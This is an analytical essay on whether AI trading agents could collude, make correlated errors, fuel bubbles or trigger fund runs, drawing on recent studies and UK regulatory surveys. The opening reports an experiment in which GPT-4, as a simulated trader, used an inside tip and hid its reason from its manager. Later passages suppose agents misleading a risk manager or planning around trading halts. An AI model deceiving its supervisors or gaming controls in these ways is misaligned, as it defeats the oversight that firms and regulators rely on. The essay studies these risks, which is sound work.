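Q-learning programs can manipulate a price but, unlike language models, cannot lie to a compliance officer. *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, published in 2023 by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, describes an experiment in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, played a stock trader under pressure to improve its results at a simulated firm. GPT-4 had been told that the firm's management disapproved of insider trading. When it received an inside tip about a merger, it bought the shares anyway and hid its real reason when reporting to its manager, though nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone.

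The market, firm and manager were all imaginary, and GPT-4 is now an old model. The experiment showed that a model could knowingly break a rule and hide this from its supervisor in a situation researchers had designed to tempt it, but not how often this would happen in ordinary work. The result is still relevant to the checks, because a manager who asks a trader to explain an unusual profit is relying on an honest answer.

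A trading agent could also try to get a higher order limit by misleading the risk manager who sets it. This would be harder if several people had to approve the increase in person than if a single employee could raise the limit after an exchange of messages.

### From simulations to live markets

The simulated markets leave out much of what real traders deal with. In the collusion experiments, each asset lasts for one round, the speculators know exactly what it is worth, and they never run out of money. Real speculators disagree about values and may hold an asset for months.

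Collusion also depended on the number of speculators, weakening as the economists increased it from four towards nine. But weaker collusion can still be profitable in a larger group, because competition cuts profits more when there are more competitors, so a cartel has more to gain. By the paper's formulas, nine speculators in a perfect cartel would earn nearly 2.8 times as much as nine competing ones. If their profits rose only a tenth of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, they would still earn about 18% more.

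A stronger objection is that the programs learned extremely slowly, needing between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle down. At one round per second during normal US stock market hours, 20 million rounds would take more than three years and 50 billion would take thousands. Firms can avoid the wait by training programs in simulated markets, as hedge funds often do. But a program trained that way has practised against imitations of its rivals, and might not collude with the real ones.

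Newer methods may learn much faster. Frick (2026), *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied a more modern learning algorithm that sets product prices. Two such algorithms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, or about two trading days at one round per second. But only 36% of the simulations produced retaliation strong enough to make a one-round deviation unprofitable. Shops also see each other's prices directly, while speculators have to guess what their rivals did from a noisy market price.

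The programs in most of these experiments were also very similar. An earlier version of the Q-learning study by Dou and colleagues describes this similarity as helpful to collusion, though not essential. When rivals differ, the stronger one may exploit the weaker instead of colluding. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes an experiment in which a Q-learning program that used a neural network exploited an ordinary one, and the two did not collude. Real trading firms work hard to outperform their rivals, which should make collusion less stable. But collusion would become more likely if many firms bought their AI from the same supplier.

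Learning programs do not always trade well. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, compared AI traders with the best possible strategy in a simulated market with realistic patterns of returns. The AI traders behaved broadly as they should but fell short of that strategy in some conditions. Still, collusion does not seem to require great skill. A table of 46,500 scores was enough to produce it, and today's AI agents are far more capable.

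There is little evidence from live markets. Dou and colleagues report that Gary Gensler, while he chaired the SEC, remarked that machines in high-frequency trading already showed cooperative behaviour without human input, but his remark does not document a case. They also cite research finding that pricing algorithms had raised the prices of real products. No regulator appears to have confirmed a case in which AI traders taught themselves to collude or build a bubble in a real financial market.

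That absence is only weak evidence that it isn't happening, because outsiders cannot see firms' algorithms, and learned caution looks much like ordinary prudence. A regulator with access to the programs could use the economists' test and retrain copies of two firms' programs together without letting them see past prices. If their profits then fell to the competitive level, the originals had probably been using those prices to deter each other from competing.

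## Whether AI agents could fail at many institutions at once

Programs that learn to collude have to adjust to each other over many rounds. AI agents at different firms could also do harm together without interacting, if they made the same mistake at the same time.

Suppose 200 firms each run a trading agent, and each agent has a 1% chance on any day of failing so badly that its firm switches it off and has to sell its holdings. If the failures are independent, about two firms have to sell on a typical day, and the chance of 20 or more having to sell on the same day is less than one in a trillion. The other firms can buy what those two need to sell, as Goldman Sachs did for Knight. But if all the failures have the same cause, no firm has to sell on 99 days out of 100, and all 200 have to sell on the other day. Each firm's own records would look the same in both cases, with one bad day in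 a hundred. Even if every kill switch worked perfectly, 200 firms could still need buyers at once, much as quantitative funds did in August 2007.

Sheldon Mills, who led a review of AI for the FCA, wrote that as AI moves from recommending actions to taking them, "risks shift from harm within a single firm towards system-wide harms", according to CIO Dive. How far this applies to trading depends largely on how similar the agents' mistakes are.

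### The risk that more agents cannot remove

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) splits each agent's order into two parts. One part responds to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, pushing the price toward that value. The other part covers everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or an analyst's opinion. "Error" is a convenient name for this part, although some of these reactions may be sensible.

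Suppose there are *N* agents, each agent's error has variance *σ*² (a measure of how widely it varies), and the average correlation between two agents' errors is *ρ*. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always move together. To get the variance of the average error, add up the *N* variances and the *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, which average *ρσ*², and divide by *N*²:

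[*Nσ*² + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρσ*²] / *N*² = (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

The first term on the right shrinks as the number of agents grows, because unrelated errors cancel out. The second term, which Ross and colleagues call a risk floor, doesn't contain *N*, so adding agents doesn't change it.

They estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The table applies the formula to these figures.

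| Number of agents | Variance of the average error | Variance if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| No limit | 0.0100 | 0 |

Even an unlimited number of these models together would be only about as reliable as two models with unrelated errors. Suppose 1,000 agents in a market each place a mistaken order, typically of $1 million, sometimes to buy and sometimes to sell. If their errors were unrelated, most of the mistakes would cancel, leaving a net order of about $32 million. With a correlation of 0.48, the net order would be about $690 million, even though the individual orders were no larger.

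### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

To estimate the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which differed in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, removed the part that the price gap explained, and compared what was left for all 21 pairs of models.

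Pairs of more capable models made more similar errors, whether general ability was measured by exam-style questions or by users' preferences between chatbots. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues concluded that buying models from a wider range of companies would not remove the main source of the correlation.

That conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are not 21 independent observations. Only about three pairs consist of models from the same company, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Ross and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues, who compared more than 350 language models, found roughly 60% agreement on incorrect answers, and attributed it to shared architectures. If that is right, using different suppliers might help when their models actually work differently.

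Part of the correlation may also have a less worrying explanation. The researchers removed only the response to the price gap, so two models that reacted sensibly to the same analyst would count as having correlated errors. Better models may agree more often because they read the analysts' views more accurately. Averaging five answers matters less. It hides some random variation, so a single agent's decisions would vary more than 0.021 suggests, but random variation cancels out across many agents and would not change the floor.

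### Better prices until the information is wrong

Ross and colleagues then let agents trade in a simulated market for one asset. Its true value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. The AI agents in each market were copies of one language model, and the other traders bought and sold at random. As the share of AI agents rose, the average gap between price and true value fell for all three models tested. With only AI agents trading, the average gap was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which traded most aggressively when the price differed from the true value, and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was the most cautious.

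Similar behaviour can help a market when the agents have good information, because they all push the price in the right direction. Ross and colleagues still describe the result as mixed, because the agents improved prices on average but made the worst moments more unstable.

In the next experiment, every agent received eight false comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. An agent that accepted them would treat an asset worth 120 as worth about 90, and might sell at 100 when it should buy. In markets made up entirely of AI agents, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level with random traders alone. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three on general tests,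 but its share was below the 50% expected from chance.

The comments misled the agents and also told them to trade on the lower value, so the experiment is closer to an attacker planting instructions in a news feed than to an ordinary false rumour. It is still relevant to real markets, where many firms may buy the same feed. But each simulated market used only one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether differences between models would protect a real market. The researchers also didn't vary the number of agents, which would have tested the risk floor directly.

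The agents had limits on their cash and holdings, but Ross and colleagues describe no trading halts. A halt triggered by large price moves would not have addressed part of the harm anyway, because the agents held the price down when the asset's value jumped to 120. The cash limits also made the agents behave more alike, because agents that started with identical portfolios reached their limits at about the same time. Real firms with similar risk limits could have the same problem.

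### When every investor leaves the fund

Investors can also cause a crisis by withdrawing money together. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank bulletin, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents deciding whether to redeem their mutual fund shares for cash. A strong fund survives even if everyone redeems, and a very weak one fails even if no one does. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on what the investors do, so it makes sense for each investor to do what the others do.

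Agents using Q-learning all redeemed, even when the economy was strong and the fund was safe. The cause is similar to the learning flaw that made some simulated speculators trade too cautiously. Suppose redeeming always pays $1, while staying pays $1.50 nine times out of ten and nothing the other time. Staying pays $1.35 on average. But if an agent gives each new result a weight of 0.2, two failures in a row reduce its score for staying from 1.35 to 0.86. It then switches to redeeming and gets little further evidence about staying. When several investors learn this way, each one that redeems can also make the fund more likely to fail.

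Agents using language models never redeemed when the economy was strong. In the middle range they were unpredictable. Some stayed and others redeemed, although they were identical and had the same instructions. Their written reasoning contained different predictions about what the other investors would do. When the researchers gave each agent its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy, the predictions became more alike and the agents made the same choice. The Q-learning agents didn't respond to this information.

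Agents that use the same model do not always act together. Identical language models split when nothing in their instructions favoured one prediction, and converged when they had something to base a prediction on. A regulator might prefer agreement, because it makes withdrawals easier to predict, but a fund in difficulty might be better off if some of its investors stayed. Anand and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers may be needed to slow withdrawals in a crisis.

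### Agents that ignore the crowd

Hansen and Lee (2025) reached a more reassuring result in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper. They repeated an experiment that other economists had run with 32 finance professionals in London, but with language models as the traders. Traders took turns to buy, sell or do nothing with an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each had a private signal about the asset's value that was right 70% of the time, and could see what earlier traders had done. Herding meant following those earlier traders regardless of one's own signal.

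In the first version of the experiment, the best strategy was always to follow the private signal. The AI agents did so fully in 61% of their decisions, and the professionals in 46%. In the second version, prices adjusted so slowly that copying others was sometimes more profitable. The AI agents still followed their own signals 97% of the time and never herded, while the professionals followed theirs 51% of the time.

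The agents seem to have avoided herding partly by overlooking useful evidence. In nearly two-thirds of their explanations, they worked out the asset's value from the private signal alone. A good signal implied a value of 70, so an agent might sell at 80 even after a long run of purchases by traders who probably had good signals too. Hansen and Lee then told the agents when copying was the best choice. With this guidance, the agents in the second version herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Telling an agent to act as a professional trader trained to maximise profit made little difference on its own. But a firm that trained its agents on past profits might unintentionally teach them when to copy, and would have good reason to keep the agents that learned this.

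These findings conflict less with those of Ross and colleagues than they seem to, because agents can think alike without copying one another. Each agent in the Federal Reserve study had its own signal. If eight agents follow independent signals that are each wrong 30% of the time, the chance that all eight are wrong is about one in 15,000. If all eight instead rely on the same news report, which is also wrong 30% of the time, the chance is 30%. Neither group would be herding by Hansen and Lee's definition.

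Their paper also gives a small example of a shared mistake. When they used red for a good signal and green for a bad one, the reverse of the usual meaning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the wrong trade in every decision. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest of the four models, was unaffected. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes of this kind, even if their remaining mistakes are more alike.

### Why some experiments produce bubbles

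Several experiments in 2025 suggested that AI traders would calm markets. Hansen and Lee cite one by Henning and colleagues, in which language models priced an asset close to its true value. Research published in 2026 is less encouraging, mainly because it covers more models and includes trading between different models.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market where six agents forecast the price for 50 periods and earned more for accurate forecasts. The asset paid an average of 3 per period and the interest rate was 5%, so its true value was 3/0.05, or 60. The price in each period was:

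(average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 60. If they all forecast 200, the price is about 193, so an exaggerated forecast nearly comes true. The only fixed limit was a maximum forecast of 1,000, and the agents didn't learn about it unless they tried to exceed it.

When all six agents used the same model, five of the 15 models produced bubbles in at least some runs, with prices more than five times the true value for at least three periods. Groups of people had produced bubbles in five of six markets. Three models, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, kept the price at or very near 60. The other seven avoided bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased.

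Weak models couldn't extrapolate a trend well enough to start a bubble, and the strongest ones worked out the true value. Bubbles came mostly from models of intermediate ability that also made aggressive forecasts. One of these, Qwen3-14B, produced bubbles with its reasoning mode on and none with it off.

Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market. Only two of them produced bubbles on their own, but the mixed market had bubbles in about half of its 50 runs. Some bubbles appeared after a long calm period, so a regulator who watched only the first half of such a run would have had no warning.

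The better models failed to keep the price down because they adapted to the other agents. In markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash each began by forecasting 60, lost money, and switched to following the trend. Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict what the other agents would forecast. It earned an average of 536 per period, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini, but it made the bubbles shorter and sharper. After the peak, the price halved in about six periods, compared with almost nine when all six agents were Qwen3-14B.

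This is modest evidence of strategic awareness, since Gemini 3 Flash profited by modelling other traders and made the market less stable. However, it sometimes used the price formula, which the researchers had not given it. It had probably learned about the original experiment from its training data, which may have helped it. The agents also made forecasts without having to pay for any trades, so the size of these bubbles is weak evidence of how large bubbles would be in a market where traders can run out of cash.

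In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) gave their agents cash and shares to trade. They tested 14 models and prohibited borrowing and short selling, but some of the markets still had bubbles. Like many people, the agents sold shares that had gained value too quickly, held on to shares that had lost value, and expected recent price moves to continue. Prompts that discouraged these habits made bubbles smaller, and prompts that encouraged them made bubbles larger.

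Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could use prompts as guardrails. This would take little effort, but it would give many firms the same instructions, and a badly worded one could affect them all at once. The prompts would work best alongside limits that don't depend on how an agent interprets its instructions.

The experiments therefore disagree partly because they tested agents under different conditions. Markets tended to be stable when each agent had its own information, or when the agents all used one model that could work out the true value. They were less stable when agents received the same false information or used different models. Real markets will have both of these sources of instability, but they will also have people and older programs that may trade in the opposite direction.

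### How much agents can do without approval

Few British financial firms let AI agents act freely. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA, came out on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full version, which asked about agents. The last column converts the percentages into approximate numbers of firms.

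| Use of AI agents | Share of full responses | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Acting within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Acting alone, but needing approval for some actions | 22% | 23 |
| Acting with broad autonomy | 2% | 2 |
| Executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers, including plans for the next year | At most 9% for each | 9 or fewer |

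The groups overlap, and the figures count firms rather than money, so a small firm counts as much as a giant one. The largest traders appear cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't allow AI to decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report summarised in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

This caution explains why there is so little real evidence about agents failing together, but markets may still have many learning programs. Anand and colleagues estimate that machine learning drives 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. That seems high compared with earlier research, in which most algorithms still followed rules written by people, and it may include all algorithmic trading. Whatever the true share, a program that predicts the next price move has much less freedom than an agent that chooses its own strategy.

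Firms already share more of the underlying technology than the 2% figure might suggest. DIGIT reported that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems firms considered most important, up from 35% in 2024. Three companies accounted for 79% of firms' reported cloud and computing relationships. Only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, according to 凤凰网. A faulty software update could therefore reach many firms before any had tested it properly.

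Using different models would not necessarily prevent simultaneous failures. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that workshop members said speed, autonomy and shared dependencies could cause related failures at several firms even if their models differed. For example, if two agents use different models but the same data feed, a fault in the feed can mislead both.

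Business Quarter reported that in November the FPC still saw only limited use of agents in systemically important functions, but called for safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority. The FPC also considered agents that act for customers, which some institutions have restricted from using accounts automatically. These agents would be harder to contain because a bank can't switch off its depositors' software. It can block the agents' access, but during a panic that would also keep people from money they need and might frighten others into withdrawing.

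The same Bank of England report describes a recent case in which similar strategies caused trouble, with no known role for AI agents. Many hedge funds borrow to make similar trades in several countries' government bonds. When some of them cut their borrowing, they apparently helped push up French bond yields. The effects on other markets, including British government bonds, were limited. That is a mildly encouraging sign of how markets handle correlated selling, but the FPC still thinks heavy selling by indebted funds could make a severe crisis worse.

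### Experiments that would separate the readings

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, has drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, with contributions from the Bank of England. According to Business Quarter, they cover areas including management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. These are sensible precautions for individual firms, and good incident reports might help regulators notice the same fault in several places. But a firm that tests only its own agent can't find out how similar that agent's mistakes are to those of its rivals' agents. Hansen and Lee note that the FSB itself warned in 2024 that widespread use of AI could make market movements more correlated.

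Central banks are trying to study the problem more directly. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to build *Project Logos* (2026), a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to see how the agents interpret information, divide up their money and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. They also plan to put the market under stress and try out interventions, according to a BIS poster, and to produce a prototype and a report. The project was still in progress in June 2026 and had not published results.

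Comparing the two kinds of manager is a good start because it shows whether language models add to the danger or only do what simpler programs would. It would be a better test of whether the checks are robust if the researchers also ran each group with and without realistic checks, including margin requirements, position limits and market-wide halts. They could include the market-wide kill switch that Sarah Breeden raised, and would need to give the agents time to adapt to the rules.

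The view that the checks are robust would gain support if they kept losses within the traders' deposits and the clearing house's reserves for both the fixed-rule managers and the language models, even when the language models made highly correlated mistakes. The support would be stronger if this still held when the researchers replaced weaker models with stronger ones. The view that the algorithms were simple would gain support if the checks contained losses for the fixed-rule managers but not for the language models, especially if the damage grew with the models' ability.

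If the language models caused more damage, the researchers would still need to find out why. They could give each agent different news and see whether the losses fell. If the losses fell, the main problem would be shared information, and a wider choice of data suppliers might help. If the losses stayed high, the researchers could hide the thresholds that trigger trading halts from the agents. A large drop in losses would then suggest that the agents had been planning around the checks.

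Even a thorough simulation of portfolio managers would leave out much of what happens in a fast market, where most willing buyers can disappear within seconds. If the simulated market stayed calm, that would therefore be stronger evidence about pension funds than about high-frequency traders. Regulators could also measure correlation among the models that firms actually use, as Ross and colleagues recommend. The Bank of England could ask firms to name those models in its next survey, then test all the models on the same trading scenarios. A low correlation would make simultaneous failures less likely, though firms would still share data feeds and cloud suppliers. If the correlation were high, the Bank would know which models to include when it tests the checks.
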